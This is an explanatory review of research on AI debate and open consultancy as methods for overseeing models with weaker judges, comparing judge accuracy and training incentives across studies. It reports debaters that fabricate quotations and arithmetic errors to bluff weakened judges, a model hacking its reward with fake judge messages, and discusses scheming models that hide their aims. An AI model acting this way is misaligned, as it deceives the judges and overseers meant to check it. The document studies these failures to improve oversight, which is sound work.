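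Carro and colleagues also gave model judges a true or false general belief in the prompt. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% correct when given a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when given a true one, moving further towards the assigned belief in both cases. The prompt told the judge to respond from the perspective of that belief, so these results may partly measure how well it follows instructions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given a false belief, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so debates can correct some model judges that have been assigned a false belief.

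Human judges gained most from pooling their verdicts. When several people judged the same debate and the researchers weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Model judges got no significant benefit from voting. If the judge used in training is a single weaker model, as it usually is, the human results are a poor guide to the quality of the rewards it gives.

### What the reward can change

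The verdict in an assigned-side debate can reward a model for arguing well, but it can't reward the model for picking the right answer. Let $w_T$ be a debater's average reward when it defends the true answer and $w_F$ its average reward when it defends the false one. With a fair coin, training tries to increase

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w_T + \tfrac{1}{2}w_F.$$

The model can raise $w_T$ or $w_F$ by arguing better, but it can't change the two halves. Suppose instead that it chose the true answer with probability *c* and its opponent had to take the other. Its average reward would be

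$$c\,w_T + (1-c)\,w_F,$$

and raising *c* would pay whenever $w_T$ is larger than $w_F$. The model judges of Khan and colleagues were right 76% of the time, so the true side earned 0.76 and the false side 0.24. Moving from always false to always true would be worth 0.52 per debate. Under assignment, the model has no way to collect that difference.

In many training algorithms, the false side's low reward doesn't discourage falsehood in general, because the algorithms compare each argument with others written for the same prompt, and the prompt includes the side. If false arguments win 24% of the time on average, one that wins 40% of the time counts as a success, and the algorithm makes it more likely. A true argument that wins 60% of the time counts as a failure because true arguments usually win 76% of the time. Michael and colleagues similarly separated the sides in their contest for people,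 ranking debaters who defended correct answers on one leaderboard and those who defended incorrect answers on another, so nobody lost rank by drawing the false side.

Roger points out that assigning sides also affects how a model reasons. Suppose the only way to find out whether a mathematical statement is true is to do a long calculation. A debater that does the calculation in front of the judge will refute its own side half the time and lose, so the safer habit is to start from the assigned conclusion and look for support. A private scratchpad, like the one Khan and colleagues gave their debaters, reduces this problem by letting the model work out the truth out of the judge's sight. But a model assigned the false side still has to keep the result from the judge.

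The author who replied to Roger agreed that real debate training should be different, and said the reward for winning should also train whatever part of the system picks the answer. The model would then choose the answer it expected to be most convincing and debate it against the next most promising one. The author said the experiments had used an even split partly because nobody had yet got debate training to work, so there was no trained model whose preferences could set the odds.

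### Training runs with assigned sides

In Radhakrishnan's 2023 run of this kind of training, a version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of the two answers to a question about a story. A judge model read both arguments and gave the answers raw scores, $l_A$ and $l_B$, which determined its probabilities. The argument for A received a reward of $l_A - l_B$, and the argument for B received $l_B - l_A$. If the judge gave A an 80% chance, the rewards were about +1.39 and −1.39. Training then used both rewards to update the model that had written the arguments.

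Each side wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. Earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to engage with an opponent, so the debater had to anticipate objections instead. Before training, Radhakrishnan checked that the model could argue for wrong answers and did not refuse.

Later versions of the trained debater beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested it on 500 others. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. But stronger debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

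A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the improvement that this run had lacked, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned a Llama model through self-play, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. The judge in the earlier consultancy experiments had been credulous, so they first trained a calibrated one, whose stated confidence should match how often it is right. Michael said in his talk that debate was the only protocol in which judge accuracy rose significantly as the debater got stronger. This supports the idea that practice on both sides can help the judge, because the true side gains more from the practice.

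Both runs used the same dataset of story questions, each with two answers. Newer training runs have mostly stopped assigning sides. Kenton and colleagues (2026) cite both runs as examples of the design they departed from. They let the first debater write its own solution to a mathematics problem, and the concurrent run by Wells and colleagues did the same.

### Does practice on the false side produce a dishonest advocate?

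The worry about assigned sides predates the training runs. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues feared that debate would produce AIs that are good at convincing people of a claim whether or not it is true. The problem might not show until the models moved on to questions whose answers nobody could check independently.

Assignment strengthens this worry, because when a coin flip picks the side, tactics that work on either side help in every debate, while tactics that need the truth help in only about half. Suppose a confident, emphatic style raises a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points whichever answer it defends, and searching the story for a decisive quotation raises it by 8, but only on the true side, since the false side has no such quotation. With a coin flip, the search adds 4 points on average and the style adds 5. For a debater that always defended the truth,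 the search would add 8 points and the style would still add 5. The model that learns these habits is usually the one people will later ask for answers.

A defender of assignment can reply that nobody is deceived about the roles, because the prompt states the model's side and the judge knows that one of the two debaters has the wrong answer. The model might learn to make the best case for whichever side it is assigned and still answer honestly when a user asks a plain question. This seems a fair defence of arguing for a false conclusion, but it does not cover inventing evidence, which is not part of the assigned role and which the reward encourages whenever the judge fails to catch it.

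Khan and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence. As they selected more persuasive arguments, debaters with the correct answer gained more than debaters with the wrong one. In consultancy, those with the wrong answer gained more. Pressure to persuade therefore seems to favour the truth when an opponent can reply and software checks the quotations. But they selected among arguments from existing models and trained none, so the result cannot show what habits a model would acquire. Radhakrishnan did train a debater, and read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version had written them. The debater seemed to be getting better at finding the best evidence for whatever answer it had to defend, as one would expect of any competent advocate, honest or not.

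Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this directly, although they did not use assigned sides as such. One model played both debaters. The first chose its answer, and the reward led the second to keep attacking. When the researchers weakened the judge, it was easily swayed, and the second debater came to rely mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations, falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem, and put its claims in capital letters.

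Kenton and colleagues also tried prompts that told the debaters to mislead. At first, the debater that chose the answer obeyed and gave wrong solutions, and it sometimes revealed that it was doing so, for instance by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. After some training it went back to solving the problems, presumably because a correct solution was the easier way to win. The second debater, which could not choose its answer, kept inventing arithmetic errors before the weakened judge even after training, although it had the same weights and the same reward.

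This setup still differs from assigning sides by coin flip, because the second debater always attacked and so was on the true side whenever the first had made a mistake. The fabrication was also worst with a judge that the researchers had deliberately handicapped. The experiment doesn't show whether the bluffing would spread to ordinary conversation, since Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception and scheming to future work. Within the debates, the first debater's answers improved despite the bluffing. Giving each role its own weights would keep the bluffing out of the model people eventually use, but it would double the memory needed for training.

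## One debater chooses and the other must oppose

When a coin flip picks the side, the reward cannot influence which answer a model defends. In *Open consultancy*, Roger proposes letting the model choose, without adding an opponent. He considers the difficult case of a model that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Roger argues that the reward can push even such a model towards the true answer.

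### Training a consultant that picks its own answer

For a question with two possible answers, the training loop has three steps:

1. The model picks an answer.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
3. The judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. This estimate is the model's reward.

After training, the user asks the model to pick an answer as though it would have to justify its choice, and accepts that answer without involving the judge. In ordinary consultancy, the model's side is still assigned at random at this stage, and the user follows the judge's verdict.

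Let $s_T$ be the judge's estimate after reading the best case for the true answer, and $s_F$ the estimate after reading the best case for the false one. A model that knows both numbers earns more by picking the true answer whenever

$$s_T > s_F.$$

The incentive is the same whether or not the model values truth. If $s_T$ is 0.9 and $s_F$ is 0.7, the model scores 0.2 less each time it defends the false answer, and training gradually removes the habit. The judge in this example is far too trusting and would accept both answers in ordinary consultancy, but open consultancy only requires the judge to find the true case more convincing than the false one.

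If $s_F$ is higher, the model learns to pick the false answer every time. If the two are equal, a scheming model can pick the false answer without penalty, whereas coin-flip consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should choose at random instead of consulting a model. But judges will seldom know, because they usually need some idea of which answer is false to recognise that the case for it is equally convincing.

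### A noisy judge

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. In his first toy model, the judge's score for a case is drawn at random from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. The curve is centred at $+\epsilon$ for true answers and $-\epsilon$ for false ones, and $\sigma$ is much larger than $\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the true case in a debate scores 0.2 higher than the false one on average. The judge picks the case with the higher score, but the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the true case wins only 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the model has to pick an answer before it knows the noise in the judge's score. The true answer earns 0.2 more reward on average, so a model that maximises its expected reward always picks it, and the user gets 100% accuracy from a judge who is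 barely better than chance. The model has to discover this difference first, and with about 200 scored arguments for each side, the gap of 0.2 would be twice its standard error.

All of this assumes that the model cannot predict the noise. If it could, it would pick the false answer on the 44% of questions where the false case scores higher, and open consultancy would be no more accurate than debate. Roger also assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent and that seeing both cases together doesn't change either score. He calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

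His second toy model has a judge who reads only Spanish, but most of the evidence is in other languages. Suppose 2% of the quotations are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the true answer convinces the judge completely, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50%. Debate is then right about 51% of the time. A consultant that doesn't know about the language problem still does best by always defending the truth, in case its quotation is in Spanish.

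In both models, open consultancy gains because the consultant learns from many verdicts, while debate relies on one. Debate can be changed to use many verdicts too. In what Roger calls "distilled debate", a model predicts who would win and the user takes the prediction as the answer. Roger agreed that letting debate rewards train the choice of answer, as proposed in the previous section, would bring the same benefit. With the numbers above, a debater would win 56% of debates after choosing the true answer and 44% after choosing the false one, so this training would also favour the truth.

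### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, the lead author of the 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters, commented that Roger treats convincingness as a property of an argument when it also depends on the protocol. Khan said he could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either case if shown it alone, but would have to choose between them if shown both. Khan thinks debate works mostly because of this comparison.

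A consultant might score 0.9 for either claim about the square root, so it would have no reason to prefer the true one. In a debate, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one. If the opponent can point to the faulty step, the true claim might have a 0.8 chance and the false one 0.2, so arguing for the truth would score 0.6 more. Khan saw no reason to expect $s_T$ to exceed $s_F$ in consultancy when the judge lacks expertise. Where $s_T$ doesn't exceed $s_F$, he would prefer coin-flip consultancy, because a scheming model that could choose its side would mislead the judge at every opportunity.

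Roger agreed that debate will probably work better for very capable models, especially on tasks where reasoning step by step doesn't help them much, because arguments often need to answer each other. He considered it an empirical question when this begins to matter. The consultancies of Khan and colleagues gave some evidence for his condition, since consultants were much more convincing when they defended the right answer. Selecting more persuasive arguments narrowed the gap in win rates between right and wrong answers, but Roger expected the gap to widen in log-odds, which he thinks is the natural scale for the reward. For example, if the win rate rose from 90% to 98% for right answers and from 70% to 90% for wrong ones, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8, but in log-odds it would grow from about 1.35 to 1.7.

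Elasky and colleagues got results closer to what Khan feared. Their consultants also chose their own answers, and extra speeches defending an answer made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on the story questions Khan had used. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, he gave 50%, provided the consultant could reason before committing to an answer.

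### Nine tasks, with sides assigned

A few months later, Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared all these protocols on nine sets of questions, taking 128 questions from each. They reduced every question to two answers, one right and one wrong. Three of the sets were extractive, meaning the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. Five were closed, meaning everyone had the same information, and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The ninth used college-level questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, though only the last could handle images.

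In the main experiments, the researchers assigned the sides. Debates had three rounds, and for each argument the debater model wrote four versions and picked the most persuasive. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with a judge who answers alone is less flattering:

| Tasks | Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
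| Extractive | GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5 | Better |
| Extractive | Gemma 7B | No better |
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Worse |
| Closed | GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Closed | Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Closed | Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Images | Pro 1.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges slightly or not at all.

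Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did using the first version of each argument instead of the best of four. Both results count slightly against debate as a training method, because selecting the best of several arguments is an easier way to approximate the effect of training, and later rounds let a debater answer its opponent. Stronger debaters did make the judge marginally more accurate.

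The researchers also read 24 closed-task debates in which the strongest judge was wrong. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often found the flaw in the false argument, but the judge did not use it.

### Relabelling the same debates

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues asked the debater model which answer it preferred. For extractive tasks, they also gave it the article. Its preferred answer was correct on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of image questions. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched this preference. For open debate, they reused their existing debates and named the debater on the preferred side the protagonist.

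The debater prompts assigned the sides in this experiment, so no debater chose one. The model stated its preference in answer to a plain question, with no judge to persuade. The experiment can therefore show how judges treat the answers a model prefers, but not which answers a model would pick in order to win. "Open debate" also reuses the arguments and verdicts from assigned-side debate, so overall judge accuracy is almost identical by construction. The new information comes from splitting the verdicts by whether the preferred answer was right.

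Judges did somewhat better in open consultancy when the preferred answer was right, but much better in open debate when it was wrong, because they had heard someone argue for the right answer. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

Some invented numbers with this pattern show why it matters for training. Suppose the model prefers the right answer on 84 questions out of 100:

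| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right answer | 90% | 80% |
| Judge accepts a wrong answer | 85% | 55% |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 78 | 74 |
| False endorsements out of 100 | 14 | 9 |
| Extra reward for being right | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Here the judge is less accurate in open debate, but the reward for being right is five times as large. The last row affects what the model learns about picking answers more than the judge's accuracy does.

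Even the last row is only a rough guide. Roger's condition concerns the two answers to a single question, but the row compares questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and the wrong ones are probably harder to judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, where the wrong answers fell on easy and hard questions alike. If a model learned to switch answers on the hard questions, it might be no more likely to convince the judge of the correct answer than of the wrong one.

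### Should the judge just trust the consultant?

In the first version of these results, weak judges on closed tasks scored about as well with an open consultant as they did alone. Roger noticed that this was odd, because they would have scored 84% by accepting the consultant's answer every time.

His comment led the authors to a bug. They had selected the consultancies using the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. After they fixed this, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant model, and more accurate than in open debate. They would have scored about the same by always accepting the consultant's answer, so there is little sign that their judging improved on it.

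Roger saw open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and did not expect it to catch the model's mistakes. On that view, the user should trust the consultant after training. The authors replied that they still cared about the judge's verdict because the consultant would receive it as feedback in training. Both positions seem right, since they concern different stages. A judge who always agrees can't train the model, but after training, a weaker judge may only hinder it.

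Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible, lets it choose its side, and checks whether it learns to defend answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue convincingly. He suggested that adding a tiny reward for bad answers would make the experiment even better. If the consultant still stayed honest, the judge's verdicts must have been pushing it towards honesty, rather than it behaving well by luck.

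Human judges also have to choose between judging an answer themselves and trusting the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language, and let them question GPT-3.5 freely. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people could have matched that by copying its answers. Those who consulted it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often. Those who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

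In a larger experiment, 106 freelancers researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them were given a list of questions the model had written for them to investigate. The list gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A judge who knows the model is usually right may therefore look for evidence in the wrong way. Coin-flip experiments would not reveal this, because the judge starts without that expectation.

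### Choosing a side with the judge in mind

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models pick their own sides. The researchers first recorded the stances of o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 145 moral and contentious questions that survived rewording. They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked which stance it wanted to defend. In one condition, they described a judge likely to disagree with the model's recorded stance. For a model that put professional duty above retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. In the other condition, they did not describe the judge.

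The models rarely departed from their recorded stances without a description. When given one, all four switched far more often (p < 0.0001), in both debate and consultancy. Claude and Gemini switched less often when they expected an opponent, but the two GPT models switched more often, so expecting an opponent does not reliably keep a model to its recorded stance.

This bears on Roger's toy model, in which the consultant can't predict the judge's errors. A description of the judge's prejudices makes those errors partly predictable, and prompted models acted on it without any training. But the questions had no correct answers, so switching sides did not mean choosing a false answer, and the prompt had told the models to win the judge over. Switching may not have helped them win, since the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and had been told to stay objective.

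One model chose a side and the other automatically took the opposite one, as in open debate. The researchers then reran the debate with the second model choosing. They also ran simultaneous debates in which each model argued both sides, and rated persuasiveness on the chess Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In the simultaneous debates, o3 scored +111, Claude +13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88.

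The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own stances, but the gap varied a great deal. In the debates where the models took turns, Claude and o3 had nearly the same rating when arguing for what they believed. Overall, o3 was about 100 points ahead, mostly because Claude did worse when arguing against its beliefs. Consultants were also more persuasive when arguing for the side they believed, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it.

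A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the debaters and the judge share opinions. When the debaters took turns, an average of 86% of the judge's 12 verdicts on each question favored the same stance, regardless of which debater defended it. Random verdicts would give about 61%. Most language models would also give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe. If the debaters and the judge do share an opinion, the debater arguing for its belief will usually be defending what the judge already thinks, and will win more often even if its arguments are no better.

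Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to compare individual arguments outside the debates. GPT-5 rated arguments that went against a model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. These arguments won less often, so their quality did not decide the verdicts. The ratings also suggest that a debater forced to argue for a side it rejects can still argue well.

In an open debate, speaking order may help that debater too. When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, it won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no such significant effect with their judges, so the size of the advantage probably depends on the judge.

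### Training against an opponent that must attack

The training runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* come closest to comparing trained open consultancy with trained open debate. In the baseline, a weaker judge scored a lone model's mathematics solutions. This is effectively open consultancy, and Roger notes how similar his proposal is to ordinary training on human feedback. The debate version added the critic whose reward led it to attack.

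The lone model's accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. With an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. A model rewarded from an answer key reached 77.3%, so the opponent closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably worth more than the small gain of two points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

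At first, the true answer earned more reward, as Roger's condition requires. Then the lone model found tricks that persuaded the judge whether or not its answer was true, such as the fake judge messages described in the opening section, and the true answer's advantage shrank. This is the problem Khan raised, and it occurred here in training on mathematics, whereas Roger's forecast was about story questions.

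The opponent caused a different problem in early runs, which had no length limit. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. When the opponent wins regardless of the answer, the first model gets almost no reward for any answer, and again has no incentive to give the right one. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they also leave less room for honest objections that need a longer explanation.

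Open debate does not reduce the amount of arguing for false answers. As in assigned-side debate with one true answer, exactly one debater in each debate defends a falsehood, but in open debate it is usually the opponent. With the 2024 model, the opponent would be on the false side in 71% to 88% of debates, depending on the type of task. As the first debater improves, this share approaches 100%, and the opponent can win only by misleading the judge. An opponent that finds nothing wrong with an answer still has to attack it, so a judge who reads a weak objection cannot tell whether the answer is sound or the opponent has missed the flaw.

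## Both debaters choose, so they may agree or both be wrong

If an opponent attacks every answer, one remedy is to let it agree. Its objections should then be more informative, because it could have agreed instead. But two models that are free to choose may agree on a wrong answer or give different wrong answers.

Researchers have tested this in proposer-critic debates and in two-proposer debates, where each debater writes its own answer and then argues for it.

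### Verdicts that accept or reject both

Suppose two debaters each write a program for the same task. Both programs may work, or only one, or neither. A judge who has to name a single winner can be fully right only when exactly one works. If neither works, the judge has to reward a broken program. The judge therefore needs to give a separate verdict on each program.

If each debater earns 1 when the judge accepts its answer, the two rewards can add up to 2, 1 or 0, so the payoff is no longer zero-sum. A debater loses nothing when the judge accepts its opponent's program, so it has no reason to look for faults in that program. Elasky and colleagues abandoned two-proposer debate for this reason.

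In their proposer-critic version, the judge rules on one answer. The proposer wins if the judge accepts it, and the critic wins if the verdict matches its own opinion:

| | Judge accepts the answer | Judge rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic agrees** | Both win | Both lose |
| **Critic disagrees** | Proposer wins | Critic wins |

The bottom row is an ordinary contest. In the top row, the two models are on the same side, and both gain if the judge accepts the answer, whether or not it is right. (Under the 2018 rules, the judge would still have to pick a winner between two debaters who agreed.)

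### Two proposers and a weak judge

Elasky and Nakasako studied both forms in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), using existing models without any debate training. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

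The study had seven formats. Two were debates, one with two proposers and the other with a proposer and a critic. Two were matching open consultancies, one with two consultants and the other with one. In two more, the judge saw the answers but no speeches. In the seventh, the judge solved the task alone. Debaters wrote their answers first and then gave two rounds of speeches, speaking simultaneously in each round.

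Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with the matching consultancy in 16 conditions, varying the dataset, the models, the number of proposers, and whether each speech was a single attempt or the best of four. Debate did worse in 11 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. Removing the speeches left the judge's accuracy the same or better in nearly every condition.

The largest failure came when two GPT-5-mini proposers wrote programs. The judge accepted 30% of wrong answers when it saw no speeches, 39% in consultancy and 90% in debate. When both programs were wrong, it judged correctly 62% of the time in consultancy and 11% in debate. These two comparisons are nearly the same finding, since a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers judges only about 10% of them correctly.

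If these verdicts were used as rewards, a wrong program would earn 0.90 on average in debate. The maximum reward is 1, so a right program could earn at most 0.10 more. That difference could be as large as 0.61 in consultancy and 0.70 without speeches.

Compared with seeing only the answers, seeing the debate speeches changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. In every 100 verdicts, the speeches made 16 worse and improved at most 5. Consultancy speeches changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

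Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections, it assumes at least one of them must be right. It would stay more sceptical in consultancy, where the speakers do not respond to each other. This is plausible, but their preliminary data suggest that the judge was biased towards calling both programs correct. A judge who assumed only that at least one debater was right would still reject one. The debaters may instead have made both programs sound good.

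### A critic that may agree

By May 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had dropped the second proposer. With Goyal, they ran proposer-critic debates on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The critic read the proposer's answer, declared whether it agreed, and could not change its position afterwards. They again compared debate with open consultancy.

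They measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles right and wrong answers. For right answers, let *a* be the number the judge accepts and *e* the total number of errors it makes of either kind. The F1 score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+e}.$$

For wrong answers, *a* is the number the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The error rates that Elasky and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B on programming problems, show how it works:

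| Out of 100 answers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 73.7) | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 26.3) | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A judge that accepted every answer would be right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.42 because its F1 on wrong answers would be zero.

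Debate improves on consultancy almost entirely because the judge rejects more wrong answers. The judge accepted about 95% of right answers in both formats, but it accepted 33% of wrong answers in debate and 61% in consultancy. If the verdicts were used as rewards, a right answer would receive 0.62 more than a wrong one on average in debate, and 0.34 more in consultancy. The opposite happened with two proposers in February.

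In June, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems. The full set of macro-F1 scores is:

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
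| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

(The consultancy score for the third pairing is slightly lower here than in the worked example because this table uses only questions with results in every format.)

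The first five rows are the May results. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic's opening statement accounts for nearly all of the gain, and adding the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairings. In mathematics, the comparison with consultancy can mislead. The gpt-oss judge did 6 points better in debate than in consultancy, but only because the consultant's speeches had made it do worse. It did no better in debate than when it saw the answer alone.

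Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced proportions, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points, in the three successful May pairings. The objection therefore casts more doubt on how large the gain was than on whether there was one.

The wording of the judge's prompt matters more. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own answer and check everything independently. When they removed these and related instructions for the large Qwen pairing, consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while debate barely moved. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to 7.3, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains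 could shrink too. When Qwen3.5-122B was also the judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points, or 1.9 with the simpler prompt, which could be chance.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones:

- The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone.
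- The judge has to check the critic's claims for itself instead of summarising them.

One programming problem was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked out that three nodes need a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept a total of 3, and rejected the program.

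A gpt-oss judge failed in a similar situation. The proposer's program gave the right result for every *n* from 1 upwards, but printed 4 for *n* = 0, where the answer is 1. The critic pointed out this case. The judge incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These cases fit a broader pattern. In the successful pairings, judges checked the answer themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The drop is large, though the exact rates are uncertain because a model labelled these transcripts and no human checked the labels.

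It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings, and both conditions held in three and failed in two. Even the stronger judges may rely heavily on the critic. On the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably account for some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepts the critic's view without checking it.

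When both debaters choose their sides, the critic may agree with a wrong answer, and then neither model tells the judge that anything is wrong. By the rates in the May paper, the Opus critic endorsed about half of the proposer's wrong answers, and the large Qwen critic about a quarter. A critic assigned to oppose the proposer would have had to look for a flaw in those answers, although it would also have attacked the right ones.

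### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is that the May study used stronger debaters and judges in its successful pairings. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate didn't help it on programming problems in May either, although its debater was much stronger by then. This fits the idea that a judge needs some minimum ability before it can use a critic.

Faulty tests may also make both debaters appear wrong. In May, Elasky and colleagues attributed the 90% false endorsement rate to errors in the task descriptions and tests, although the February post had attributed it to the judge's credulity. They reviewed all 1,140 tasks in the original BigCodeBench and found problems in 646. For example, one task was to produce a series of dates including both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten. The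 judge accepted the programs but they failed the test, so the judge's reasonable verdict counted as an error.

Such tasks could distort the February result considerably. Both GPT-5-mini proposers passed the tests in 82% of rounds, and the other rounds probably contain a higher proportion of faulty tasks. But the judge accepted far fewer of the supposedly wrong answers in consultancy than in debate. Faulty tests explain that difference only if debate was better at showing the judge that those answers were reasonable. This is possible, since Elasky and Nakasako noticed that debates often revealed problems with a task that consultancies did not.

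Faulty tests can't explain all of debate's poor results. Debate was significantly worse than consultancy in six of the eight two-proposer comparisons, and only four of the eight used programming tasks. So at least two of the six were on ARC-AGI, where an answer only has to match a grid.

The second model's role may also matter. A second proposer has its own answer to defend, while a critic only has to check one answer and can point the judge to a specific claim. But the February study also included proposer-critic debates, and these mostly failed to beat consultancy too, so changing the role alone is unlikely to be enough. Elasky and colleagues dropped two-proposer debate instead of rerunning it with stronger models and repaired tasks, so the effects of the role, the models and the tasks can't be separated.

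### What should a critic earn for agreeing?

In the May study, the critic was told in its prompts that it would win if the verdict matched its opinion, but it was not trained on that reward. Michael commented that a debate with a critic free to agree sounded like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, and that oversight research should test models that compete. Elasky and colleagues replied that they hope to train models under both kinds of reward.

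They also proposed a reward for the cooperative version. When the models disagree, the winner gains and the loser is penalised. When they agree, both earn nothing if they are right and are penalised if they are wrong.

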